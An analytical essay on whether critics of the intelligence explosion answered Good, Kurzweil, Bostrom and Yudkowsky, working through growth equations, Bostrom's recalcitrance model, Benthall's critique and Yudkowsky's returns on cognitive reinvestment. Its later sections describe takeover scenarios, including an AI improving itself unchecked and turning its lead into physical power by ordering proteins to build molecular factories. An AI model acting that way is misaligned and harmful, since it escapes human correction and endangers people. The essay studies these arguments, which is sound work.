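# Whether critics of the intelligence explosion answered the arguments that AI safety writers made

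## What did Good and Kurzweil claim, and what counts as answering an argument?

An intelligence explosion is very fast growth in machine intelligence, caused by machines improving machines. Designing AI systems takes intelligence, so an AI that became good enough at it could build a better successor, which could then build a better one still. Writers on AI safety call this loop recursive self-improvement. Some of them think it could carry AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or months, leaving people little time to correct a mistake in the goals of the first systems. Parts of the loop already exist. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists cases in which AI systems found a faster way to multiply matrices, helped write the code for new AI systems and ran experiments to improve them.

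The statistician I. J. Good coined the term "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later popularised a related idea as "the Singularity". Longer treatments followed in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a technical report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Even after these came out, critics often responded to Good's paragraph or Kurzweil's curves. Whether they answered the case for an explosion therefore depends on which version they were addressing.

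### Good's paragraph

Most of what Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, set out to do was to explain how a brain might work and how a machine with vast artificial neural circuitry might copy it. The famous passage is three sentences long. As an argument it runs like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
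2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. So people need never invent anything after the first such machine, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Santa Clara University's website quotes the proviso in the last step, but the two best-known later quotations omit it. Yudkowsky cuts the sentence off before the proviso, and so does Kurzweil (2005), who uses the paragraph as an epigraph in *The Singularity Is Near*. The omission doesn't weaken the argument about growth, but it hides Good's worry about control.

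The argument is weakest between steps 3 and 4. Step 3 is plausible for one round. People built the first ultraintelligent machine, and it is a better designer than they are, so it can probably improve on their work. In the next round, the new machine has to improve on the old machine's work, and being a better designer than people doesn't show that it can. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that Good leaves this repetition implicit.

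Good also doesn't address how hard each improvement is. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, that machine designs one that is 5% better still, the next improvement is 2.5%, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good requires, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. To rule this out, he would need a further premise about how much extra intelligence a given gain in design ability yields. The philosopher David Chalmers later stated one, which he called the proportionality thesis: an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Yudkowsky quotes it as the key issue.

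Good also doesn't say how fast machines would improve. His premises allow each generation of machines to take thirty years to design the next, even though the word "explosion" suggests speed.

None of this seems to have been an oversight that Good would have fixed with more space. He had made the same jump in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), where he wrote that once a good enough machine is designing a better one, an explosion "will clearly occur". In 1965 he said he would not guess the principles on which the later machines would work, because ultraintelligent machines would devise them. He did think it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, so the forecast failed, but that doesn't affect his conditional claim about what would follow if someone did.

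### How fast is explosive?

Much of the later quarrel turns on words for growth, and people use "exponential" loosely. The differences are large. Here is how long a quantity takes to reach a thousand times its starting value under four rules:

| Growth | Rule | Time to a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Adds 2% of the starting value every year | About 50,000 years |
| Exponential, slow | Grows by 2% of its current value every year | About 350 years |
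| Exponential, fast | Doubles every two years | About 20 years |
| Hyperbolic | Grows by 2% in the first year, and the growth rate rises in step with the quantity | Just under 50 years |

In the hyperbolic row, the quantity first doubles after 25 years. By then its growth rate has doubled too, so the next doubling takes 12.5 years and the one after that 6.25. Infinitely many doublings fit within 50 years, and at year 50 the formula gives infinity. The slow exponential curve starts at the same 2% growth rate but has not yet tripled by year 50.

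One equation, dA/dt = k·A^p, covers all of these, where A is the capability of an AI system and k is a constant. Growth is linear if p is 0 and exponential if p is 1. If p is greater than 1, A becomes infinite at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. The exponent p measures how strongly present ability feeds back into further improvement, which Good did not specify in his paragraph.

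Growth can also be faster than exponential and still stay finite at every date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the case where A grows at a rate proportional to A times its own logarithm. The exponent itself then grows exponentially, which is called double exponential growth. The paper adds a physical condition for a singularity, which is that the time for one trip round the loop must shrink towards zero. If each generation of AI takes six months to build the next, only finitely many generations fit before any given date, however large each gain is.

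Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally, and the paper's author is unsure whether anyone working on these models does. The usual claim is that a hyperbola might fit the facts over a large increase, until growth nears some limit. A critic who replies that nothing in nature grows to infinity therefore contradicts very little of that claim.

### Kurzweil's curves

Kurzweil's subject is technology as a whole. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) proposed a theory of evolutionary processes, which he takes to include both biology and technology. He argues that progress speeds up because people use the tools from one stage to make the tools of the next. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, more money goes into improving it, so the growth rate itself rises. Any particular method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limits, and another replaces it.

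Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, showing how much computing speed a thousand dollars bought. Computing had passed through five methods, from the mechanical calculators of the 1890 US census through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. The time it took for speed per dollar to double fell from three years (1910 to 1950) to two (1950 to 1966) and then to one. He concluded that the growth was double exponential. He also estimated that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2000 rate.

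From there Kurzweil derives a date for the Singularity, 2045. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs his steps with page references in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. He predicts that in the early 2030s a thousand dollars will buy about 10^17 computations per second. The world will be spending about 10^12 dollars a year on computing, so each year's new machines will add at least 10^26 computations per second, roughly the capacity of all living human brains together. By the mid-2040s he expects a thousand dollars to buy 10^26 computations per second, and a year's production to equal a billion times all human intelligence. AI Impacts finds it unclear why a billion should be the threshold, since matching all of humanity in the 2030s would already be disruptive.

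Human engineers and markets could carry out every step of that calculation without a machine improving a machine. Kurzweil expects people to produce the software too, by scanning and reverse engineering the brain with instruments that improve exponentially. Self-improving minds do appear in his book, where he imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's, who "would come up with technology to become even more intelligent". But they arrive as a result of the trend. Good also expects human intelligence to be left far behind, while Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines and the civilization to stay human.

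So either argument could fail without refuting the other. If the price of computing stopped falling, Kurzweil's date would no longer hold, but an AI might still find better algorithms for existing chips. The price of computing could also keep falling even if self-improvement stalled.

Yudkowsky had insisted on the difference for years. In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he sorted talk of the Singularity into three schools: accelerating change (Kurzweil), an intelligence explosion (Good and himself), and the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge's view that nobody can predict what happens after smarter-than-human minds arrive. He thought the modest forms of the three supported one another but the strong forms conflicted. For example, anyone who extends Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, smoothly to 2099 assumes that smarter-than-human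 AI would not change the pace of progress, which believers in an intelligence explosion deny.

The 2013 report opens with the same warning, that the intelligence explosion "is not the same thesis as a general economic or technological speedup". Yudkowsky's example is a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which software copies of human brains do the work and the economy doubles in a matter of months, even though nobody in the model is smarter than a human.

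### What counts as an answer

A critic can be right about the future and still not have answered anyone. Four questions separate the two matters, and they apply just as well to a safety writer describing a critic:

- Does the critic attribute to the author what the author wrote?
- Is the target the strongest version published by that date?
- Does the objection contradict a premise the argument needs?
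- Did either side take account of the other's reply?

Attributing to someone a claim they didn't make is the familiar straw man. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a sceptical essay on Kurzweil, contains a mild case involving the word Singularity. It traces the word to functions that break down, usually by going to infinity, and then identifies the function as the rate of progress. Kurzweil does explain the word with the curve 1/x, but he says in both 2001 and 2005 that the growth rates "remain finite", as they do in double exponential growth. A reader of that passage in the essay could easily think Kurzweil claimed more than he did, though he is partly responsible because he chose the word.

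A critic can also quote an opponent accurately and still mislead. The philosophers Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin, in *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (2006), argued that the straw man fallacy does not always involve distorting an opponent's argument. *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008) describes a second form, in which a critic picks a relatively weak opponent and so misrepresents the opposition in general, or the state of the debate. Aikin and Casey (2017), in *Straw man*, call this the weak man, and *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014) notes that it can rest on "scrupulously accurate" depictions. Someone who in 2020 quoted Good word for word, showed that step 4 does not follow from step 3, and claimed to have refuted the intelligence explosion would have committed the weak man fallacy. The criticism of Good would be sound, but the broader claim would be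 wrong because others had by then tried to supply what he left out.

A third failing, which Aikin and Casey call the hollow man, is to attack a view that nobody in particular holds. In a 2007 post, Yudkowsky complains about something similar, vague talk of a nerd apocalypse that matches none of the three schools.

Yudkowsky's report came out in 2013 and refers to Bostrom's book as still forthcoming, so nobody writing before 2013 can be faulted for ignoring either. But by 2012 critics had better versions of the argument to answer than Good's three-sentence paragraph from 1965. Chalmers published a long philosophical treatment in 2010, and Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon published a survey in 2012, both of which Yudkowsky recommends.

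In *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue*, Aikin and Casey (2016) call the opposite mistake the iron man, which means improving an opponent's argument when one shouldn't. Crediting Good with Bostrom's equation for the speed of improvement would be an example. The strongest version of an argument means the strongest that somebody had published. A defender who repairs an argument after the criticism has conceded something to the critic.

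Writing out an argument's premises often makes it easy to check whether an objection denies one of them. Kurzweil himself said that Moore's law would end, by 2019 at the latest, so pointing this out doesn't answer him. His argument requires some other method to take over, and a critic has to deny that one will. AI Impacts mentions a more relevant objection from Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen, who disputed that the understanding needed to write human-level software is growing exponentially. Kurzweil's 2045 date depends on that growth, but Good's conditional doesn't, because it starts from a machine that somebody has already built.

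Published replies are easy to overlook. *The Singularity Is Near* has a chapter of responses to critics, with headings for the objection that exponential trends don't last forever and the objection from software. A critic who raised either objection against Kurzweil after 2005 without mentioning his response did not advance the exchange. The same is true of a safety writer who repeats an argument unchanged after someone has published an objection to it.

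## What did Bostrom argue about optimization power and recalcitrance?

Good left open how hard it would be for each machine to improve on the last. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) called that difficulty "recalcitrance" and put it into an equation. In the fourth chapter, he asks how long it would take to get from a machine about as capable as a person to one that far exceeds all of humanity. He treats when the first machine will arrive as a separate question. He also distances his argument from Kurzweil's. Early in the book, he writes that the case doesn't need curve-fitting, and he avoids the word "singularity" because people use it in too many senses.

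The takeoff begins when a system reaches what Bostrom calls the human baseline, the ability of a representative adult with the information sources and tools of 2014. At the civilization baseline, the system matches all of humanity combined, and the takeoff ends at strong superintelligence, far above that. During the takeoff, the system may pass the crossover, after which its own work drives most of its further improvement.

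A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom admits that anything quicker than a slow takeoff has no precedent "outside myth and religion", so he needs an argument for expecting a quicker one.

### The equation

The argument starts from this:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the same gain in intelligence later takes twice the effort, recalcitrance has doubled.

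Bostrom calls his equation "merely qualitative" until someone says how to measure the quantities in it. He says anyone who knew the optimization power and the rate of improvement could calculate the recalcitrance. *Superintelligence 6*, a 2014 post for an online reading group on the book, points out that this makes the equation true by definition. Any mistake must therefore be in Bostrom's claims about optimization power and recalcitrance near human level.

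Effort comes from three places: the system itself, the project that is building it, and the rest of the world.

O = O_system + O_project + O_world

The last term covers only the outside work that reaches this system. A project working in complete isolation gets none, even though its computers and scientific ideas originally came from outside.

Bostrom argued that a machine's intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance. A smarter machine supplies more design effort, which increases optimization power, but the next improvement may also be harder to find, which would increase recalcitrance.

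### Why improvement might get easier near human level

Bostrom looks first at ways of making people or organizations more intelligent, and finds most of them hard going. Better diet and education have diminishing returns, for example, and a vast amount of work on making organizations more efficient adds perhaps a couple of percent a year to humanity's total capacity. For machines, he thinks recalcitrance could fall at about the point where they reach human level. He gives several reasons:

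- **One missing insight.** Programmers may have everything they need except one key idea. When somebody finds it, the AI could jump from below human level to far above it.
- **A switch between two modes of processing.** Suppose an AI has one subsystem full of specialised tricks and another that reasons in general terms, and it always uses whichever gives the better answer. Progress in the general subsystem makes no visible difference until it overtakes the specialised one. From then on the whole system improves as fast as the general part does.
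- **Content.** An AI could learn more without getting any better at thinking. He imagines a machine that understands text as well as a ten-year-old but reads at computer speed. Within a few weeks it has mastered the Library of Congress.
- **Hardware.** A project can run more copies of a program, or run it faster, by buying computers. If the first version runs on a PC, a million dollars buys a scale-up of thousands of times.
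- **Improvements to brain emulations.** An emulation is a software copy of a scanned human brain. Making the first one requires new scanning technology and perhaps an industrial-scale park of machines. Improving it afterwards is a matter of changing software, which may be much easier.

Content and hardware create what Bostrom calls an overhang, meaning existing resources that a new AI could exploit at once. He also borrows a warning from Yudkowsky that an AI could seem dumb for years while improving steadily, and then cross the human range in a month. The reason is that a village idiot and Einstein, who seem far apart to people, are close together on a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees.

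These reasons vary in quality. One reading group comment under *Superintelligence 6* observes that the points about the two modes of processing and the village idiot both explain how people might mistake low recalcitrance for high. Neither gives a reason to think that recalcitrance is low. The remaining reason is that an insight may be missing, but that could be true of any project in any field, and a missing insight rarely turns out to matter on a large scale.

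Another commenter challenged the overhangs, asking why a machine that can read at enormous speed would have left most of the internet unread while it was learning to read, and why the project wouldn't already be using plenty of cheap hardware if it helps. Somebody replied that machines below a certain level might be unable to read at all, so the internet's text would become useful to them suddenly, but conceded that the sudden jump would then need explaining. The objection looks better now than it did in 2014, since language models took in much of the web as their abilities grew.

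Bostrom partly anticipates the point about hardware. At the end of the chapter, he allows that the first human-level machine may come from a large project using expensive supercomputers, which nobody could scale up cheaply. He also says it is hard to predict how difficult it would be to find better algorithms. The philosopher David Thorstad later built a critique on this part of the book.

### Why effort would rise

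Optimization power, the top of the fraction, has two phases. Before the crossover, people do most of the work of improving the machine. Bostrom expects their effort to grow once the machine reaches human level and looks promising, as researchers work harder and the project hires more of them and buys more computing power. The increase could be dramatic if the success surprises the world, though some of the new effort would go to competing projects.

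After the crossover, the system does most of the work of improving itself, so any gain in its ability brings a proportional gain in the effort going into the next improvement. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. Bostrom thinks the doubling time might be seconds in some scenarios, where progress needs only better algorithms or an overhang to exploit. Anything that involves building factories or computers would take longer.

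*Superintelligence 6* considers how near the crossover is, using Google as an example. Suppose that Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and that its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. They save 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. Google is using its search engine to help improve its search engine, but the feedback is tiny because searching is a small part of the job. An AI has to do most of the work of AI research before this feedback speeds up progress much.

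The group's host also used renewable energy to test whether extra effort speeds up research. Public funding rose steeply around 1980, after the oil crisis, but several measures of progress in the technology hardly responded. This is only one field, and research can take years to pay off. Still, the case illustrates that funding is not the same as optimization power.

Bostrom doesn't say how much he expects effort to grow, or how far above human level the crossover lies. A commenter in the reading group fairly objects that promising projects often attract more effort without coming to rival the rest of the world as a source of their own improvements. For Bostrom's argument to work, AI has to differ from those projects, and the chapter gives no numbers to show how much.

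### The two worked examples

Bostrom comes closest to giving numbers in Box 4, near the end of the chapter, where he solves the equation for two cases. In both, he assumes that the system puts all its intelligence into improving itself, and he measures intelligence so that O_system = I.

The simple case has constant recalcitrance, k, and no outside help:

dI/dt = I/k, so I = A·e^(t/k)

That is ordinary exponential growth, where A is the starting level.

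The other case begins before the crossover, with people supplying a constant effort c. The system doubles in capacity every 18 months, roughly the historical pace of Moore's law combined with better software. But constant effort against constant recalcitrance would give only linear growth. To get a steady doubling out of constant effort, recalcitrance must fall as the system improves, in proportion to 1/I:

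dI/dt = c/(1/I) = cI

A quantity that grows at rate c doubles in (ln 2)/c, so c is (ln 2)/18, or about 0.0385 a month. At the crossover the system contributes as much as the people do, which means that I = c and total effort has reached 2c. If recalcitrance goes on falling in the same way, then from that point on:

dI/dt = (c + I)·I

To find how long a given increase takes, rewrite this as dt = dI/(I(c + I)) and split the fraction into (1/c)·(1/I − 1/(c + I)). Integrating from I = c up to I = Nc gives:

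t = 18 · ln(2N/(N + 1)) / ln 2 months

The next doubling (N = 2) takes 18·ln(4/3)/ln 2 months, or about 7.5 months instead of 18. A thousandfold increase takes 17.97 months, which the book gives as 17.9. As N goes to infinity, the time approaches 18 months, so the system goes from the crossover to infinity in the time it used to need for one doubling.

A thousandfold increase takes only a year and a half when feedback from self-improvement is combined with falling recalcitrance. Self-improvement does little here by itself. If the feedback remains but recalcitrance stays at its value at the crossover, the increase takes about 13 and a half years. If recalcitrance falls but there is no feedback, it takes 15 years, the time needed for ten doublings at the old rate.

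Bostrom's argument depends heavily on whether recalcitrance would keep falling, and the evidence for that is thin. He infers the decline from steady doublings under constant effort. In an endnote, he admits that the effort behind Moore's law was not constant, because the semiconductor industry kept spending more and hiring more people. He suggests that including software progress might bring the doubling time per unit of effort back to about 18 months, but he gives no calculation.

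The last stretch of the curve would also be hard to achieve physically, because going from 500 to 1,000 times the crossover level takes about 19 hours. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, such growth requires each cycle of the feedback loop to keep getting shorter without limit. A training run or chip factory that needs some minimum time would break this pattern well before the 18 months were up. Bostrom does say that the trajectory would fail as the system neared the physical limits of information processing, if not sooner.

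In a review of the book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis took Bostrom to be assuming that intelligence is a potentially infinite quantity on a single scale. In reply, *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described Bostrom's equations as a toy model for setting out various possibilities. The book supports that description. Bostrom writes that both cases are "intended for illustration only", and an endnote explains that he draws intelligence as one-dimensional to keep the picture simple. He uses the box to claim that feedback around the crossover strongly tends to make the takeoff faster than it would otherwise have been.

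We can't tell from that comparison whether to expect a takeoff to last weeks or centuries. Bostrom is bolder near the start of the chapter, where he writes, "If and when a takeoff occurs, it will likely be explosive." By the end he writes that a fast or medium takeoff "looks more likely", that he cannot exclude a slow one, and that the shape of the recalcitrance curve is "not yet well characterized". His forecast therefore depends on his reasons for expecting low recalcitrance and rising effort, which the equation helps to organise but doesn't strengthen.

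### Benthall's equation

Sebastian Benthall, of the School of Information at Berkeley, focused his criticism on recalcitrance, the denominator in Bostrom's fraction. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, which he put online in 2017, Benthall (2015) breaks the book's argument into numbered propositions and states which ones he will accept for the sake of discussion. This is a better start than most critics made, because he addresses a detailed version of the argument and makes clear which part he disputes.

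He lets effort rise with intelligence, as Bostrom does, but he lets recalcitrance rise with it too. With a, b, m and n as positive constants:

dI/dt = (aI + b)/(mI + n)

Here aI is the system's own effort and b is outside help. When I is very large, b and n hardly matter and the right-hand side approaches a/m, so growth becomes linear. The system puts more and more effort into improving itself, but each improvement becomes harder in proportion, and the two effects cancel. Benthall concludes that there would be no intelligence explosion. He adds that the rate approaches a/m from below, which is true only if an > bm. If an < bm, the rate starts above a/m and falls, but growth still ends up linear.

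Benthall introduces this model by writing that "Bostrom does not mention the possibility of recalcitrance increasing in intelligence". That is wrong. One page after the equation, Bostrom writes that the easiest improvements often come first, "leading to diminishing returns (increasing recalcitrance) as low-hanging fruits are depleted". Benthall gives the same reason for rising recalcitrance, in nearly the same words, and presents it as missing from the book. Bostrom also says that after an initial plunge the recalcitrance of brain emulations "may rise again", once programmers have used up the obvious savings. He adds that a fast takeoff could happen even with recalcitrance "moderately increasing", if effort grows quickly enough.

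Bostrom discusses rising recalcitrance in words, but he works out only two cases, and recalcitrance is constant in one and falling in the other. Benthall worked out the case where it rises.

### Does the mathematics still hurt?

It does some damage, because "moderately" has to stop somewhere and Bostrom never says where. Suppose that a system does all of its own improving and starts out gaining 1% a day. The shape of the recalcitrance curve then makes this much difference:

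| As intelligence rises, recalcitrance | Growth | Time to a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion | Hyperbolic | About 100 days |
| Stays constant | Exponential | About 1.9 years |
| Rises with the square root | Quadratic | About 17 years |
| Rises in proportion | Linear | About 270 years |

In the square-root row, recalcitrance doubles each time intelligence quadruples, which most people would call a moderate increase. The feedback still makes growth accelerate, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* places quadratic growth between linear and exponential. But a takeoff that would have taken two years now takes 17. Bostrom claims that explosive growth follows for "a fairly wide range" of recalcitrance curves, but the table suggests that the range is narrower than it sounds, at least at this starting speed.

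Benthall's argument leaves out the starting speed, though, which matters just as much. If the system gains 1% of its starting level a minute, even linear growth takes it to a thousand times that level in about ten weeks. A linear takeoff can therefore leave people very little time if the rate a/m is large compared with the starting level.

He also treats long-run growth as though it determined growth near human level. If a, b and n are 1, m is 0.001, and I starts at 1, recalcitrance rises linearly, as he wants, and growth eventually becomes linear. But recalcitrance only about doubles while intelligence increases a thousandfold, and that increase takes just 16% longer than it would with constant recalcitrance. To stop growth from accelerating, recalcitrance would have to rise by at least as large a percentage as effort does between human level and superintelligence, and the paper contains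 no evidence that it would.

Box 4's comparative claim, that feedback makes the takeoff faster than it would otherwise be, holds even under Benthall's assumptions. Bostrom said the box was meant to show only this. Setting a to zero removes the system's own contribution, and Benthall's equation then gives growth that keeps slowing down, roughly as the square root of time. With the contribution included, growth is linear.

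The algebra does cast doubt on the forecast that a fast or medium takeoff is more likely than a slow one. That forecast requires recalcitrance to stay fairly low until far above human level. *Superintelligence 6* reconstructs the chapter in ten steps, and the eighth is that recalcitrance won't grow much between the crossover and superintelligence. The post cites no page for that step. The closest passage in the chapter is in Box 4, where Bostrom says recalcitrance "might well decline" around the human baseline and remain low for some distance past the crossover. He refers back to the missing insight and the overhangs for support, but an overhang is a one-off gain, since a system can't get the same benefit from reading the library twice.

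### Four limits on prediction

Benthall knew he needed a reason to expect high recalcitrance, and he tries to give one in the second half of his paper. He focuses on one skill, prediction, because so many others depend on it, including hacking and manipulating people. He argues that if a system can't easily get better at predicting, it can't set off an intelligence explosion by itself.

His ideal predictor follows Bayes' theorem:

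P(H|D) = P(D|H)·P(H)/P(D)

P(H) is the prior, the probability that the system gives to a hypothesis before it sees the data. P(D|H) is how likely the data would be if the hypothesis were true, and P(D) is how likely the data are overall. The result, P(H|D), is the probability that the system should give the hypothesis afterwards. He finds four ways in which such a predictor could improve:

- **Accuracy.** Real systems only approximate the formula, so they can learn to calculate it more exactly. Once the calculation is perfect, there is nothing more to gain.
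- **Speed.** A system can find faster algorithms, but its hardware sets a maximum.
- **Prior.** The prior is whatever the system believes independently of the data. Changing it without new data would be guesswork, so he calls its recalcitrance infinite.
- **Data.** Better data improve predictions without any fixed limit. But the system has to get them from the outside world, and how hard that is depends on the environment.

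He concludes from this that the barriers to self-improvement through algorithms alone are "prohibitively high" for an intelligence explosion. To predict better, a system would mainly need faster hardware and better data.

Accuracy and speed do have limits, but the paper doesn't show that people are close to them. A ceiling a million times above human level would also have infinite recalcitrance, and it wouldn't protect anyone. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, a 2016 preprint by Kaj Sotala, gives some evidence about how far people are from the limits. In a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues, the best participants predicted political events more accurately than professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified data. Their forecasts 300 days ahead were also better than other participants' forecasts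 100 days ahead. Most of the questions were outside their expertise. So there was room to improve on what trained people do, even with less information. The tournament can't show how much further a machine could go.

The limit on the prior holds by definition, because anything a system learns from experience counts in this model as data, not as part of the prior. One reader of the paper objected that, for a real system, picking up good starting assumptions from earlier experience is a large part of becoming capable. If those assumptions count as data, the fixed prior doesn't show that improvement is hard.

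That brings the question back to data and hardware, which Bostrom had already considered. He wrote that even if recalcitrance in the algorithms were very high, overall recalcitrance could still be low, because a system could also gain from content and from more computers. An AI that reads the internet gets better data, and one whose owners buy it more processors gets faster hardware. Benthall set out to show that a sealed-off system couldn't explode, but Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on a sealed-off system exploding.

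Benthall's fallback argument is that new data and hardware may become harder to get as the system grows. This is a fair objection to an important premise, and Bostrom himself expects the price of computing to rise as digital minds take over more of the world's machines. But Benthall raises it only as a possibility and doesn't estimate how quickly this would happen. He says twice that he does not have a decisive argument against an intelligence explosion, although he subtitled his paper as a refutation of Bostrom.

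### The replies

The direct answers came from readers of LessWrong, a forum that covers AI risk among other topics, after Benthall posted the paper there as *Don't Fear the Reaper*. He said the argument was more than a year old, he hadn't kept up with the field, and he wanted to know where the debate had moved since Bostrom's book.

The most damaging reply was that he had conflated two claims. Hardly anyone disputes that self-improvement must stop somewhere, but he had shown only that, and whether it would stop near human level is contested. Another reader stated the mathematical condition almost exactly, saying that recalcitrance would have to increase at least linearly with intelligence in the range of interest. This reader partly agreed with him about hardware, since AlphaGo and Watson had used state-of-the-art machines during development and had no great reserve left to exploit. But the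 reader thought a data overhang was almost impossible to avoid, because an AI could read the internet.

Another reader partly agreed with him, saying that recalcitrance can't be constant and must rise with a system's capability. This reader wrote that mould in a fridge and a nuclear explosion both look exponential at first and then level off, and that the difference between them is scale.

Benthall had missed the passage where Bostrom's book discusses rising recalcitrance, and nobody in the *Don't Fear the Reaper* thread told him about it. One commenter came about as close as anyone did, remarking that Bostrom presumably believes there are more easy improvements available than Benthall does. Bostrom doesn't seem to have replied in print.

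## What did Yudkowsky argue about returns on cognitive reinvestment?

Bostrom gave reasons why a machine near human level might be easy to improve, but little evidence about what would happen as it got smarter. A year earlier, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky had looked for such evidence in the fossil record, computer chess, the chip industry and the history of science. He asked how much more ability an AI gains when it uses the ability it has to get more computing power, think faster or improve its algorithms. He called this the returns on cognitive reinvestment.

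Yudkowsky assumes that the AI is trying to improve as fast as it can and that nobody is trying to stop it, so that the argument about speed doesn't turn into one about motives or policing. He also declines to define intelligence precisely, and he criticises two writers whose definitions of self-improvement he thinks beg the question. Matt Mahoney required an isolated program to increase its Kolmogorov complexity (the length of its shortest description), which can grow only as the logarithm of time. Selmer Bringsjord required a machine to turn itself into one that can compute what no ordinary computer can. An AI could fail both tests and still invent powerful technology, so neither result contradicts the claim at issue.

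### Fermi's pile

Yudkowsky introduces the idea of returns with the first artificial nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks built in Chicago in 1942. A neutron can split a uranium atom, which releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. Each neutron leads to k new ones on average. If k is 0.9, an extra neutron leads to 0.9 more, then 0.81, and so on, for a total of ten including the first. If k is above one, the total grows without limit.

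The physicist Enrico Fermi raised k by slowly pulling out a neutron-absorbing rod in stages. At first, the neutron level rose after each pull and then flattened out. After the last pull, k was only 1.0006, but the level kept rising and doubled every two minutes until Fermi's team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later.

The doubling took two minutes because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrive late, when the products of fission break down. Fission releases the rest, called prompt neutrons, at once. Prompt neutrons alone gave a k of 0.9946, so the reaction would have died out without the delayed ones. If prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. A doubling takes about 1,150 generations of neutrons in both cases, but the average generation is much shorter when the reaction doesn't depend on delayed neutrons.

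The same distinction applies to AI. A system that must wait for a new chip factory before each improvement may get a large return and still grow slowly. A system that can rewrite its own code or rent more computers can reinvest its gains at once. Yudkowsky compares this second case to a reaction that runs on prompt neutrons.

Yudkowsky says in a footnote that he isn't arguing by analogy, so a critic can't answer him by pointing out that minds aren't uranium. He notes himself that an AI might work around an obstacle, whereas uranium doesn't push the rod back out, so he looks to economics for a model. He adds that Fermi could predict the last pull of the rod because he understood neutrons, and that nobody understands cognitive algorithms nearly as well.

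### Fizzle, combustion or explosion

If k is below one, the result is what Yudkowsky calls an intelligence fizzle. Many problems in computer science have so many possible solutions that steady gains require exponentially more computing. An AI that puts effort w into improving itself might therefore get back only log(w). If w is 1,000, the first round returns 6.908, using natural logarithms. Adding this to the original effort raises the return to log(1,006.908), or 6.915, and the next round raises it by less than 0.00001. In such a world, millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only a little more than one copy, and Moore's law would end because faster chips wouldn't be worth making.

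This is the objection from diminishing returns. Yudkowsky stated it on the fourth page of his report, so a later critic who raises it needs to address his reply. He deals less well with the people who held it. He writes that he knows of nobody who has defended a fizzle seriously and at length. He is "pretty sure" he has heard a version based on hardware several times, but he didn't keep the references. That comes close to arguing against a position nobody holds, though he asks readers to send him a source.

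If k is slightly above one, he expects "intelligence combustion". The world economy is already full of intelligent agents who reinvest what they earn, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades. On this view, there is no reason for AI to behave differently, and one AI would be insignificant beside seven billion people. Growth would speed up gradually as AI labour became cheaper. He attributes the view roughly to Hanson, but notes that Hanson hasn't confirmed the summary.

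The explosion requires a prompt k far above one. Yudkowsky argues that evolution didn't need exponentially more time for each improvement in the brains of our hominid ancestors. People have also never been able to use the gains from farming or science to give themselves larger brains, faster neurons or better neural algorithms. An AI could do all three, so he expects its growth to be much faster than ours. He doesn't commit to how long the period before superintelligence would last, which might be seconds, days, months or years.

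His scenario makes four assumptions, and a critic would have to deny at least one:

- The AI can make large gains by doing better computer science than the people who built it.
- It can make them on computers it already has or can get quickly, without new chip factories.
- It can go on reinvesting until it is far better than people at solving problems.
- It can turn that lead into physical power. His example is an AI that works out how proteins fold, orders custom proteins from laboratories and uses them to build molecular factories.

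The example in the last of these has been partly tested. Yudkowsky thought that if protein structure prediction could be solved by thought alone, molecular nanotechnology would probably follow very soon. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved structure prediction in 2020, using a large amount of laboratory data, and the nanotechnology hasn't followed. He had a far more capable AI in mind, but predicting structures was evidently not the main obstacle.

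### Why not extend a historical curve?

The historical record contains evidence for every opinion about returns on cognitive reinvestment. A chess program needs exponentially more computing power for each steady gain in rating, which suggests that an intelligence explosion would fizzle out. But chess software has also improved enormously. Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, with Deep Rybka 3, a later program rated about 500 points higher on roughly a fifth of the computing power. Intel has had to spend exponentially more on research, but its chips have improved faster than its spending has risen.

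Yudkowsky thinks a good model of how effort produces ability should fit all of these observations, because they are all true. He thinks it is a mistake to choose one of the curves and declare that AI will follow it.

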